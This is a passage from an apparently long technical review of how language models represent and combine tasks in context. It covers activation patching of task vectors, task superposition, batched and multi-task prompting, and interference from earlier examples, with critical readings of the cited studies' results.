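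These failures don't explain the missing capital in Li and colleagues' mixed answers, because a single vector restores capitals well when the answer is one word. But they do mean that when a patch fails on a new kind of long answer, researchers need a one-word control before they attribute the failure to length.

### Replacing one token or all of them

Cheng and Zhang make the stronger claim that patching a single position fails altogether. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task in the form "In: … Out: …" and overwrote one hidden state, either at the last token of the last example or at the first token of the query, with an average from ten prompts for a different task. Neither patch made the model switch tasks at any of its 28 layers.

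They then replaced the hidden states of all the example tokens together, at layer 8. For their best pair of tasks, the model wrote the query in capitals in 96% of 50 trials, even though its own examples called for repeating the word. The mean over all 56 ordered pairs was only 16.7%. (Their full table, with ten trials per pair, averages nearer 12%.) Only seven pairs reached 50%.

For the best pair, replacing only the example outputs gave 94% transfer and replacing only the inputs gave 0%, which agrees with the routes Bakalova and colleagues traced. Nearly all the outputs had to change for high transfer. In three pairs that transferred well, replacing ten of about 19 output tokens produced 10% transfer, and replacing all of them produced 90%.

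The low mean is more puzzling than the success. After the replacement, the layers above layer 8 process something very like the other task's examples, so one might expect the other task to take over in most cases. Misalignment may be one obstacle, because if the examples differ in length, a hidden state from an output may end up in the position of an input or a separator. Some pairs also can't work because, for example, a number has no antonym.

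A few of the successes are also doubtful. Cheng and Zhang report 100% transfer when they inserted states from the uppercase task into prompts about doubling numbers. But "17" in capitals is still "17", so by their definition a model that copied the number would count as having switched tasks.

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples encode a template for the output, including how many tokens it has. If they are right, this would matter for longer answers. For their main evidence, they took states from a task in which the model always writes a word twice and put them into prompts where the query includes the number of repetitions, as in "cat 3". The transfer worked 100% of the time when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four.

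This test can't support the conclusion, because at two repetitions both tasks have the same correct answer, "cat cat". If the patch had done nothing and the model had carried on with its own task, the scores would still have been 100%, 0% and 0%. In another analysis, Cheng and Zhang found no significant relation between transfer and the difference in token counts, which also goes against their conclusion. A pair that differs only in a full stop after the capitalised word gives better support for some kind of template, since transfer there was 0%.

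### The separator before the answer

Hendel and colleagues had already redirected a model by intervening at one position. They left a full set of examples for one task in the prompt and injected another task's vector at the last arrow. The two tasks in each pair take the same kind of input.

| Examples in the prompt | Injected vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
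| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next letter | Uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The list result is the weakest of the three. Without any examples, the LLaMA models picked the first item 77 to 96% of the time, so erasing the information gathered at the arrow might be enough to bring that answer back. The other two results are much harder to explain this way, because zero-shot accuracy on uppercase and "-ing" forms was 0.00 in every model that Hendel and colleagues tried.

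The most likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of token. In Cheng and Zhang's prompts, the counterpart of the last arrow is the colon after the final "Out", and they report no patch there. (They did try a token they call the separator, listed between the last example and the query, but only at layer 14.)

Failure at the last example token is expected from the other experiments. The final colon can still attend to the outputs of the other four examples, all of which show the original task. Cheng and Zhang found that adding noise to the last example token alone did no damage. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues could erase some of the capitals without lowering accuracy.

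The first token of the query is also a poor place to intervene. Li and colleagues found that tokens before the answer colon rarely transfer a task, even into a zero-shot prompt, which has no competing examples. At the last layer, a patch at either of Cheng and Zhang's tokens couldn't have changed the next word, because no attention layer remains to carry its effect to later tokens.

The final separator is different because the model computes the next word directly from the hidden state at that position. Overwriting this state at a middle layer replaces any information it held about the original task with information about the new one. Later layers can still attend to the old examples, which may partly explain why accuracy on uppercase was only 0.77.

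The layers where patching worked best also fit this account. In LLaMA 7B, patching the example answers worked best at layers 6 to 10 of 32, and patching the last separator worked best at layers 12 to 15. In Cheng and Zhang's best pair, replacing the example tokens worked best at layer 8 of 28, and transfer had fallen to 10% by layer 16, presumably because the later tokens had already received the information they use from the examples.

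Cheng and Zhang also suggest that earlier vectors worked because researchers had averaged them over many prompts. That could explain why function vectors worked, but not Hendel and colleagues' vectors, each of which came from a single prompt.

The choice of tasks may account for some of the difference. Many of Cheng and Zhang's pairs barely transferred even when every example token changed, so a failure at one token is weak evidence about them. The uppercase and repeated-word pair is a better test because the other task can clearly take over. Patching the colon after the final "Out" in that pair, at each layer in turn, would show whether the two studies conflict.

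## Two tasks competing for the same position

In the antonym–capital–French answer, only one task is correct at each position. Xiong and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments introduced the idea of task superposition, wrote prompts that don't specify which task to apply to the query. They shuffled together 20 examples of each of three or four tasks and added one query at the end. Only the first query in this table is theirs.

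| Tasks mixed in the prompt | Query | Answers that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add, in digits, English, French or Spanish | 91 + 83 | 174, or the same number in words |
| Capital, continent, name in capital letters | Greece | Athens, Europe, GREECE |
| Copy the first number, copy the second, add them | 12@34 | 12, 34, 46 |
| First or last letter, small or capital | bread | b, B, d, D |

GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B were tested on 100 prompts of each kind. In all four sets, every model gave a non-negligible median probability to the answers for at least two tasks.

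### Working through "91 + 83"

Xiong and colleagues describe the effect with a formula that they themselves call an over-simplification:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the possible tasks. P(task | prompt) is the weight the model gives to a task after reading the examples, and P(output | task, prompt) is the probability of the output if the model were doing only that task.

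Llama-3 70B gave the answer "174" a probability of 0.522, and gave the three answers in words 0.217, 0.132 and 0.111. If the model had weighted the four kinds of addition equally and never made a mistake, "174" would have had a probability of 0.25, with 0.25 × 1 coming from the digits task and nothing from the other three.

These add up to 0.981, which leaves only 0.019 for every other output, including any misspelled numbers. Even for the weakest language, P(output | task, prompt) must therefore be at least 0.111 / (0.111 + 0.019), or about 0.85, assuming that a mistake on one task never produces the correct answer to another. The uneven split therefore comes almost entirely from the task weights, even though the prompt had 20 examples of each task.

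The preferences differ between models. On the addition tasks, Qwen-1.5 72B favoured English words. GPT-3.5 had no strong preference on those tasks, but it strongly favoured capitals over both continents and capitalised names. The preferences could plausibly come from training text, since sums there are usually followed by digits, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The results for the letter tasks are harder to interpret. All three models gave almost no probability to the last letter, and much of the probability went to outputs that matched none of the tasks. The models may have given the last-letter tasks little weight, or they may have been unable to do them. Testing the models on a prompt with only last-letter examples would distinguish between these two explanations.

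In a separate test with six number tasks, such as doubling, squaring and adding one, larger Qwen-1.5 models (from a range of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters) generally placed more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and their probabilities more closely matched the mix of tasks in the examples. The improvement is relative, since Llama-3 70B is larger than any of these models and still gave one task twice its share.

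### After the first token

Most of the written-out sums take several tokens. The probability of such an answer is a product over its tokens u_1, u_2 and so on:

P(answer | prompt) = P(u_1 | prompt) × P(u_2 | prompt, u_1) × …

The model computes each factor at a different step, with the earlier tokens already in the context. This weakens the paper's claim that the models perform the tasks simultaneously in a single inference call. In French, every number from 100 to 199 begins with "cent", so the model can give "cent" a high probability without having worked out "soixante-quatorze", which it could do after "cent" is in the context. The country and letter tasks are better evidence for simultaneous work, because many of their answers are short enough to be one token.

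The first token also changes the task weights. By Bayes' rule,

P(task | prompt, u_1) ∝ P(u_1 | task, prompt) P(task | prompt)

Once the model has written "cent", the first factor is close to zero for digits, English and Spanish, so French has nearly all the weight. If two answers begin with the same token, the choice stays open until they differ. Someone who always takes the most likely token will see "174" and no evidence of the other three answers.

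Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". They list it as a limitation but don't measure it, and they hope for decoding methods that keep several answers going at once. Such methods could be useful, but the formula predicts the collapse, and a correct answer requires it, because a mixed answer like "cent seventy-four" would be wrong for all four tasks.

It would be more surprising if the collapse continued into the next query. After one answer in French, 21 of the 81 examples are French, so a model that followed the counts would raise the weight of French only from 0.250 to 0.259. Over a very long series of queries, the share of French answers would settle at a value that varies from run to run, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. This follows from a standard result about drawing balls from an urn and returning each with another of the same colour. The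 paper's remark covers only tokens within an answer, so it doesn't establish what happens across queries.

### When the position settles the task

The same formula applies to mixed-generation tasks if the task weights can depend on the position i:

P(output at i | prompt, earlier outputs) ≈ Σ P(output | task, …) P(task | prompt, i)

In the antonym–capital–French prompt, the correct weights are 1 for antonyms at position one and 1 for capitals at position two. The model has to switch tasks, but the prompt makes clear which task belongs at each position. In the mixed addition prompt, the correct weights are arguably 0.25 for each task, and attending to position would not favor one task over the others.

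So a model's ability to blend tasks doesn't explain how it produces a mixed answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the colon vector strongly favoured the first of the three subtasks. If it had been an even blend, patching it in should sometimes have turned "upper" into a French word. A blend with fixed weights also wouldn't suit the later words, unless something else in the model changed the weights at each comma.

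### A small model that never saw a mixture

Text on the internet contains lists that mix several kinds of item, and large models could have learned from these lists to split their probability between tasks. To test whether a model needs such mixed examples, Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model of about 86 million parameters from scratch. Its inputs were strings of eight characters, and each of its eight tasks was to return the character at a different position. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task.

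They then mixed examples of the second-character and sixth-character tasks. With equal numbers of each, the model gave each task's answer a probability of roughly 0.5, and the probabilities changed as they varied the mix. A second model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly when they mixed examples of adding 2 and adding 6.

The measured values of P(task | prompt) looked more like each task's share of the examples than like a belief about which single task produced the whole prompt, although an appendix mentions that the curves were somewhat S-shaped. Such a belief would be plausible, since every training prompt came from a single task, and it would explain the even split. But it doesn't explain the probabilities when one task has more examples. Suppose that 12 of 20 examples show the second character and 8 show the sixth, and that each example favours its own task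 by ten to one (an invented figure). The odds are then 10¹² to 10⁸, or 10,000 to 1, so the model should be almost certain of the second character, whereas a model that follows the proportions would give 0.6 and 0.4.

A tally is easier to explain if the model adds its examples together internally. Wang and colleagues found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its examples, and they suggest this as a possible mechanism for task superposition. They see no obvious winner-take-all process at the stage where the vector forms, though later layers may still make the tasks compete. The link to task superposition is a conjecture, because one rule always fitted every example in their own prompts.

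### Averaging two task vectors

Xiong and colleagues looked for the blend inside Llama-3 8B. They computed each task vector by averaging the vectors at the last separator of 100 prompts, each with 60 examples. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks. With two tasks, they fell roughly on the line between the two task vectors, at a point that depended on the proportions of the mix. The plots show only two directions, which the researchers chose because they separate the tasks well, so the vectors could differ in directions not shown.

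They then built a blend directly, for example from the vectors for copying the first and the second number:

V = λ V_first + (1 − λ) V_second

When they patched V into a query without examples, the model gave probability to both answers. This only partly matched the results from real mixed prompts, because more probability went to irrelevant outputs and the split followed λ less closely. For a blend of translating numbers into German and into Italian, irrelevant outputs together received a large share of the probability, though the two correct answers were usually still the most likely.

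Both differences would appear even in a very simple model. If the layers above the patch were linear, averaging two vectors would average the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and the probabilities would combine as

P(y) ∝ P_first(y)^λ × P_second(y)^(1 − λ)

With invented numbers, and a single irrelevant output, this gives:

| Patched vector | First answer | Second answer | Irrelevant output |
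| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V_first | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| V_second | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| Blend, λ = 0.75 | 0.883 | 0.089 | 0.028 |

The irrelevant output gains because both vectors give it the same score, while the vector for the other task lowers each correct answer's score. The three-quarters blend also gives the first answer much more than a three-quarters share. Real layers aren't linear, so the actual cause may be different. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending vectors is enough to produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

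### A seven-layer transformer built by hand

The paper also contains a proof that a transformer with seven layers, and one attention head per task in each layer, can perform several tasks in superposition. The researchers choose the weights themselves:

1. For every example, the network applies each task to the input and subtracts the answer given in the prompt.
2. A difference near zero means that the example fits the task, and the network marks it with a 1.
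3. It averages these marks, which gives the share p of examples that fit each task.
4. It applies every task to the query and adds up the results, weighted according to p.

This proves that the transformer architecture allows task superposition. It doesn't show that training would produce these weights, as Xiong and colleagues point out, or that Llama works this way. The tasks are also built in from the start, so the network only has to recognise them.

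Even the weighting is approximate. In the version they write out, a task with share p gets the weight 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2p)). This is exact at p = 0.5, but four equally common tasks would each get 0.38 instead of 0.25, and a task with no examples would get 0.27 instead of 0. They note that a more accurate version is possible.

### Blends that track the evidence

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* gives a more precise account of such blends, mostly in small transformers trained from scratch. In its simplest experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of one loaded die, and the model has to predict the next roll. The die is the task. With three dice in training, the hidden state h after some number of rolls is close to

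h ≈ μ + ν + β_1 θ_1 + β_2 θ_2 + β_3 θ_3

μ is the average hidden state at that position, ν depends only on the latest roll, and θ_k, the task vector of die k, is the average shift in the hidden state after many rolls of that die. The weights β_k are at least zero and add up to 1. They closely followed the Bayesian probability that each die had produced the rolls so far, and the same was true for two other kinds of sequence, although the fit was worse in some late layers.

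The researchers then replaced the weights with random ones and compared the model's predictions with those the new weights imply. The mismatch, measured by KL divergence (zero when two distributions are identical), fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. So the blend controls the output in these models.

When training also included many rare dice, the model could handle dice it had never seen by using a separate set of directions, nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated more than all of the model's gain from context on the common dice, but only 12% of its gain on new ones. Removing the other set eliminated 4% of the gain on the common dice and 96% on the new ones.

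For pretrained language models, the evidence is only observational. In 12 models of up to 8 billion parameters, hidden states moved towards the vector for the correct word task as the prompt included more examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on one of three personas rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the number of statements by that persona in the prompt increased from 0 to 128.

This agrees with Xiong and colleagues on the geometry, but may not agree on what sets the weights. Each die sequence comes from a single die, so more rolls remove the uncertainty about which one, whereas a mixed prompt has no single true task, and doubling its length doesn't change the proportions. One test would be to give the dice model rolls from two dice in turn. If its weights are beliefs about a single die, they should settle on whichever die best fits all the rolls together, possibly the third die, which produced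 none of them. If the weights are a tally of the rolls from each die, they should stay split between the two.

### When one task should win

Some prompts seem to mix tasks even though only one task fits every example. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, give the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The task is to name the producer. The Hwasong-6 is a missile made by North Korea, which is also a country, so that example fits the task of naming a country too, but "Siri: Apple" doesn't. The correct answer is "Dodge", but the model wrote "America".

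The researchers looked at attention heads whose outputs, when converted into words, describe a task, such as "company" or "city". Compared with prompts that had the same queries and the same number of clear examples, the ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the producer task, and activated them less strongly. The heads for the country task were more active. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. In a separate test, they strengthened the heads for the intended task on prompts that the model had got wrong. This corrected some of the answers, so a weak task signal can cause failure.

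Adding examples doesn't help much if they are ambiguous too. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with examples that identify one, using two, four or eight at a time. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples on both tasks, and the gap generally widened with more examples.

Models can partly correct for this by attending more to the informative examples. In one set of Wang and colleagues' prompts for Gemma 2 2B, seven of the ten examples fitted both the correct rule and a wrong one, while three fitted only the correct rule. When the researchers blocked attention between the examples, those three received 32% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples, close to the 30% they would get if it were spread evenly. In the intact model they received 61%, and the other 39% still went to the seven ambiguous examples.

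## Several problems answered in one reply

Many of the experiments described so far removed the examples to see what a hidden state could do without them. When a model receives ten questions at once, all the instructions stay in the prompt, so a drop in accuracy can't come from missing task information. The drop can still have causes other than interference, such as a skipped question or a badly formatted answer.

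People put several questions in one prompt mainly to save money, because the shared instructions then appear only once. *Batch Prompting* (2023) introduced the method and reports accuracy similar to or better than that of separate prompts on ten datasets covering commonsense questions, arithmetic and language understanding.

In their 2024 study of batched problems, Wang and colleagues tested seven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, on batches of 3 to 100 items from six classification benchmarks. One task was to judge whether each sentence was positive or negative. The prompts gave instructions but no examples. Average accuracy was 75.5% for items sent one at a time and 72.3% for batches. It generally fell as the batches grew, but usually stayed above 90% of the single-item accuracy. Batching therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but every item in a batch called for the same task, so the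 study didn't measure the effect of switching between tasks.

### Early and late answers

Wang and colleagues found no clear tendency for errors to collect at the beginning or end of a batch. However, they plotted the cumulative share of errors across positions, and this method could easily miss a decline of a few points. If accuracy fell steadily from 80% at the first item to 70% at the last, the first half of the batch would still contain 45% of the errors, and the curve would look almost straight.

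Position matters much more when each answer requires long reasoning. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, tested 34 models by joining consecutive questions from a benchmark into one prompt. Each question appeared once in every position, so the average difficulty was the same at each. These are accuracies in per cent for three of the models, with the "several" figures averaged over four batch sizes:

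| Model | School arithmetic: alone | Several | MATH500: alone | Several | AIME 2024: alone | Several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 81.7 | 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 72.9 | 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5 | 89.1 | 93.0 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 16.5 |

MATH500 is a harder set of mathematics problems, and the AIME is an American competition for school students. Accuracy fell far more on the AIME than on arithmetic, even though the AIME batches had only 2 to 5 questions and the arithmetic batches had 3 to 12.

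A heatmap by Pan and colleagues shows that earlier questions scored higher and that scores on later ones fell as the batches grew. They suggest that models skip later questions, and that long reasoning about the first question disturbs what follows and uses up the output space. Skipping questions was one of DeepSeek-R1's two most common errors on the AIME. For the smaller Light-R1-7B, endless repetition and cut-off answers made up nearly half of the errors. Raising the output limit from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

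Models also did better when the easy questions came first, which Pan and colleagues attribute to shorter reasoning at the start. Models that did well on batches tended to use fewer tokens on the first question when more questions followed.

All the questions in a prompt came from one benchmark, so switching between tasks can't explain these losses, which seem to come mostly from the length of the reasoning. An antonym–capital–French answer has only three words, so in this respect it is closer to Wang and colleagues' classification batches than to the AIME. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less.

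### Listing instead of labelling

The form of the answer made a bigger difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments than the number of items. Suppose a prompt contains five sentences, of which the first and fourth are positive. A model can label them in order, or it can list the numbers that belong to each class:

| Form of the answer | Correct reply |
| --- | --- |
| Label every item | 1 positive, 2 negative, 3 negative, 4 positive, 5 negative |
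| List every class | positive: 1, 4; negative: 2, 3, 5 |
| List one class per prompt | 1, 4 (and in a separate prompt: 2, 3, 5) |

The replies contain the same information, but accuracy was 12.1 points lower when the model listed all the classes together and 32.0 points lower when it listed one class per prompt. There was a gap even with three or five items.

The scoring may explain part of the larger gap. With one class per prompt, the model gets credit for an item only if it treats it correctly in every prompt. One benchmark sorts news into four topics, so each article requires four correct decisions. If each decision were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only 66% of the time. Models often put an item in two classes or in none. When they listed all the classes in one reply, they could use the lists they had already written to avoid this.

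The smaller gap needs another explanation. To check whether the models could select numbers, Wang and colleagues replaced each news text with its correct label. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then made almost no mistakes, so the difficulty lies in classifying and selecting together. One possible reason is that a model labelling items in order can classify each one just before writing its label, whereas a model answering "1, 4" must also classify the second and third items without writing anything about them.

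If that were the only problem, asking the model to label the items first should remove it. Wang and colleagues tried this with one worked example, and it helped, but the gap remained. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, report that the drop also occurs with few-shot prompts, with step-by-step reasoning and on newly made synthetic data. The 2024 version interprets the drop as a lack of true understanding, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, since the models classify the texts well when they answer in another form.

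### Different tasks in the same reply

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring interference between tasks using reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks, including arithmetic, commonsense questions and tracking objects as they change hands. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 problems, all from different benchmarks. They tested only GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B, and ran GPT-3.5 both with and without a request to reason step by step.

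The researchers compared the model's accuracy on each benchmark in each kind of mixed prompt with its accuracy on single problems. Accuracy was lower in the mixed prompts in 81.7% of the 540 comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points, and higher in the rest, by an average of 2.9 points. The mean loss across all comparisons was about 10.5 points.

Some of this loss would occur without mixing, since performance tends to fall as batches grow even when all the problems come from one benchmark. But the models handled those single-benchmark batches about as well as single problems, so mixing probably accounts for much of the loss. The answers also had to take different forms (yes or no, a letter, or a free response), so a model could lose marks for using the wrong form even if its reasoning was no worse.

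The mixed prompts could provide better evidence than these averages. Their benchmarks appeared in random order, so none was tied to one position. Single-benchmark batches also exist for two of the same sizes, 2 and 10. Comparing the two kinds of batch at each position would control for length and show where the extra loss occurs.

*Degradation of Multi-Task Prompting Across Six NLP Tasks and LLM Families* (2025), published in *Electronics*, tested six open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 film reviews, adding tasks to the prompt one at a time. At first the models only had to copy a review into a JSON record. The researchers then added translation into Italian, sentiment (positive or negative), emotion (one of five), genre (one of ten), and finally the names of people, organisations and places.

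Sentiment stayed within a few points throughout in every model. Emotion and genre often dropped sharply, especially when the names were added. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Emotion: four tasks | Emotion: six tasks | Emotion: six tasks, new order | Genre: five tasks | Genre: six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 | 57.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 8.6 | 21.3 | 63.6 | 46.6 |
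| DeepSeek R1 7B | 41.1 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 52.6 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 3.2 |

Qwen3 4B was much steadier. It stayed between 42.5 and 45.9% on emotion and lost only 3.7 points on genre.

The researchers attribute the drops to competition for limited resources inside the model, but the lowest scores may have another cause. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five emotions and 10% of the time with ten genres. Gemma's 1.5% and 3.2% are far below those rates, so the model can't simply have become worse at recognising emotions and genres. It may have left the fields out or used labels that weren't on the list. The full prompt did disturb the answer, but counting missing fields and unlisted labels would show whether it also disturbed the model's judgement of the review.

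It's also hard to say how much accuracy the models lost on these tasks overall, because copying the review was the only task they did alone. The emotion task first appeared alongside three others, so Llama's 59.2% may already reflect some interference.

The new order kept the copying task first and moved translation from second to last. Mistral's accuracy on emotion was 12.7 points higher than with the original order, although the prompt asked for the same six tasks. The researchers found the same general pattern in both orders and concluded that the model matters more than the order. That conclusion seems fair for Gemma and Qwen3, but testing two of the hundreds of possible orders is not enough to rule out a large effect of order in other models.

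Some of the averages in this study are also misleading. The researchers report an average improvement of 8.1% for Llama and 12.5% for DeepSeek, and interpret this as tasks helping each other. Averaging the percentage changes for each task roughly reproduces both numbers, and a single task accounts for each average gain. DeepSeek's score for copying reviews rose from 32.0% to 70.6%, and Llama's translation score more than doubled from a very low start. Both models got worse at the emotion and genre tasks.

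### When a joint prompt does better

Combining tasks can also raise accuracy. *Multi-Task Inference* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 5,000 instances from 25 tasks, each with two or three subtasks. In about half of the tasks, the second subtask depends on the first. For example, the model picks the one question that a passage can answer and then answers it. In the others, the subtasks share a context but don't depend on each other.

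The researchers gave 11 models the subtasks either in one prompt or in successive prompts, with one worked example each time. An instance counted as correct only if every subtask was right. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Dependent steps: separate | Joint | Independent parts: separate | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 25.8 | 43.2 | 35.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.9 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
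| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 8.0 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.5 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 30B | 8.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Joint prompts raised accuracy by an average of 12.1 points for GPT-4 and 9.3 for Llama 2 across both kinds of task. The paper's abstract gives 12.4 and 7.3, apparently the difference between the joint-prompt score on dependent steps and the separate-prompt score on all tasks. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

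An earlier subtask can help with a later one by narrowing what the model has to do. Once the model has chosen the right question about the passage, it only has to find one answer. In a test with GPT-3.5, the odds of getting one subtask right were 8.4 times higher when the other was right in tasks with dependent steps, and 2.6 times higher in tasks with independent parts. Easy passages probably explain some of this, since they help with both subtasks. The narrowing can't easily explain the advantage of joint prompts, because the separate method also passed the first answer to the second prompt.

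Son and colleagues therefore tested whether a later subtask helps an earlier one by adding either the second instruction or its context to a prompt for the first subtask alone. Accuracy on the first subtask rose in 12 of 16 comparisons and fell in four, though they describe the improvement as consistent. The largest gain was 9.6 points, for Tulu 13B, and most of the other gains were under three points.

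They also read 107 cases that GPT-4 got right only with the joint prompt. In 25% of them, it had given no answer to the separate prompt, apparently because no option seemed good enough. In another 8%, it had given several answers. When the joint prompt includes a next step that asks about "the question you have chosen", the model can infer that it should choose exactly one. Only 9% involved using information from the later task or planning ahead, and 58% showed no pattern.

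At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from clearer expectations about the answer. A supplementary test supports this. It used mainly translation and summarization and scored overlap with a reference text, so matching one exact answer mattered less. Joint prompts lowered the score on the first output in 10 of 11 models and on the final output in nine. GPT-4 fell from 0.47 to 0.39 on the first output and from 0.39 to 0.38 on the final one. Son and colleagues emphasise the result for the final output and suggest that these tasks help each other less. The larger loss on the first output is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found for long reasoning. However, the two outputs here often required different tasks, so position may not be the cause.

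When answers are correlated, keeping them completely separate can throw away useful information. *SCBO* (2026) describes a method for simulating people's survey answers that groups and orders related questions, so that the model can use a respondent's earlier answers to predict later ones.

### Instructions without examples

Most of these studies used models trained to follow instructions, whereas Li and colleagues used the pre-trained versions of Gemma 3 and let examples define the task. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. They asked several models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, either one at a time or in batches of five, without examples:

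| Model | One at a time | Batch of five | Average number of answers to the batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 80.5% | 79.4% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, pre-trained only | 78.5% | 60.6% | 5.04 |
| GPT-3 175B, pre-trained only | 66.6% | 64.4% | 5.08 |
| GPT-3 1.3B, pre-trained only | 63.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, instruction-tuned | 78.2% | 4.0% | 1.2 |

The two models at the bottom of the table failed mostly because they didn't give five answers. The pre-trained Llama-3 gave five but still lost 18 points, while the instruction-tuned version lost one.

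Few-shot prompts should reduce the first problem, because every example shows how many answers to give. In the antonym–capital–French prompt, the examples also show which task belongs at each position. Losses with instructions alone may therefore overstate how much a pre-trained model would lose with eight examples.

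## Examples of one task that disturb another

A prompt can contain examples or conversation turns from a task that the model should no longer perform. If these lower accuracy even though the prompt also shows or states the right task, the loss is interference in the strict sense. The experiments on this question all change the task before the model begins its answer, so they don't measure the effect of changing tasks partway through an answer.

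### From linear to quadratic functions

In the number sequences that Rød and colleagues gave their small transformers, each input is a pair of random numbers (x_1, x_2), and each function has its own pair of hidden weights (w_1, w_2):

linear: y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2

quadratic: y = (w_1 x_1² + w_2 x_2²) / √3

Each training sequence contained examples of only one function. In the test, the model received up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed without any marker by up to 20 of a quadratic function, and had to predict the quadratic function's output for one more input.

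With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost always near zero. Linear examples raised the error, and quadratic examples then lowered it, each by less than the one before. When only a few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear examples caused most of the increase, but when many followed, the error grew more evenly with the number of linear examples.

The researchers call this context stickiness, as if the model had settled on the linear task and was slow to give it up. But a much simpler process could produce similar curves. Suppose a program assumes that every example is quadratic and picks the weights that give the smallest squared error over all of them. The linear outputs have no correlation with the squared inputs, so they only pull the estimated weights towards zero. With n_l linear and n_q quadratic examples, the program's error on a quadratic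 query is roughly

2 × (n_l / (n_l + n_q))²

where 2 is the error from always answering zero. This gives the following calculated (not measured) errors:

| Quadratic examples | No linear examples | 2 linear | 10 linear | 20 linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The formula ignores sampling noise, but it has the same general shape as the results, with a steep early rise in the top row and a more even one in the bottom row, even though this program never had a linear task to abandon. The curves therefore can't show whether the trained model keeps applying the earlier task or just averages examples that it can't distinguish. Rød and colleagues leave a comparison with ordinary regression to future work. Another check would be querying the model at both x and −x. A quadratic function gives the same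 output for both, while a linear one gives opposite outputs, so any difference between the two predictions would come from the linear task.

The order of training also mattered. When the test switched from linear to quadratic examples, the model that recovered fastest had trained on linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic ones for the second. A model trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. But the first model did much worse when the test switched from quadratic to linear, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. If they are right, it may have recovered quickly from the linear examples partly because it no longer treated linear functions as a possibility.

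A third model was trained on linear functions first and then on a mixture, and its recovery fell between those of the other two. It is a fairer comparison with the randomly trained model, since both were trained on both functions until the end. It recovered better than the random model even though quadratic functions made up only a quarter of its training, compared with half for the random model. So the order of training probably has some effect of its own.

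The antonym–capital–French prompt is easier in one respect, because its examples show when to switch, whereas Rød and colleagues' models had never received a sequence with a switch. A prompt that starts with plain antonyms and only later moves to mixed lines would be a closer parallel.

Pretrained models show a similar weakness with facts. In all 39 models tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier information disturbed the recall of later information more than the reverse. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that when a prompt keeps updating the same entry, models' wrong answers tend to be the entry's earlier values. However, models may handle a replaced fact differently from a finished task.

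### Separate parts and successive steps

Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, gave models ten examples drawn from two simple tasks, each shown alone, and then a query that needed both. In some combinations, each task applies to its own part of the input. For example, if one task adds one to numbers and the other capitalizes words, "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". In others, one task applies to the result of the other. If an asterisk means that a word is capitalized and parentheses mean that two words are swapped, "( * bell * ford )" becomes "FORD BELL".

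These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the two examples above. The "combined" columns are for prompts whose examples showed both tasks together.

| Model | Separate parts: simple examples | Combined examples | Successive steps: simple examples | Combined examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
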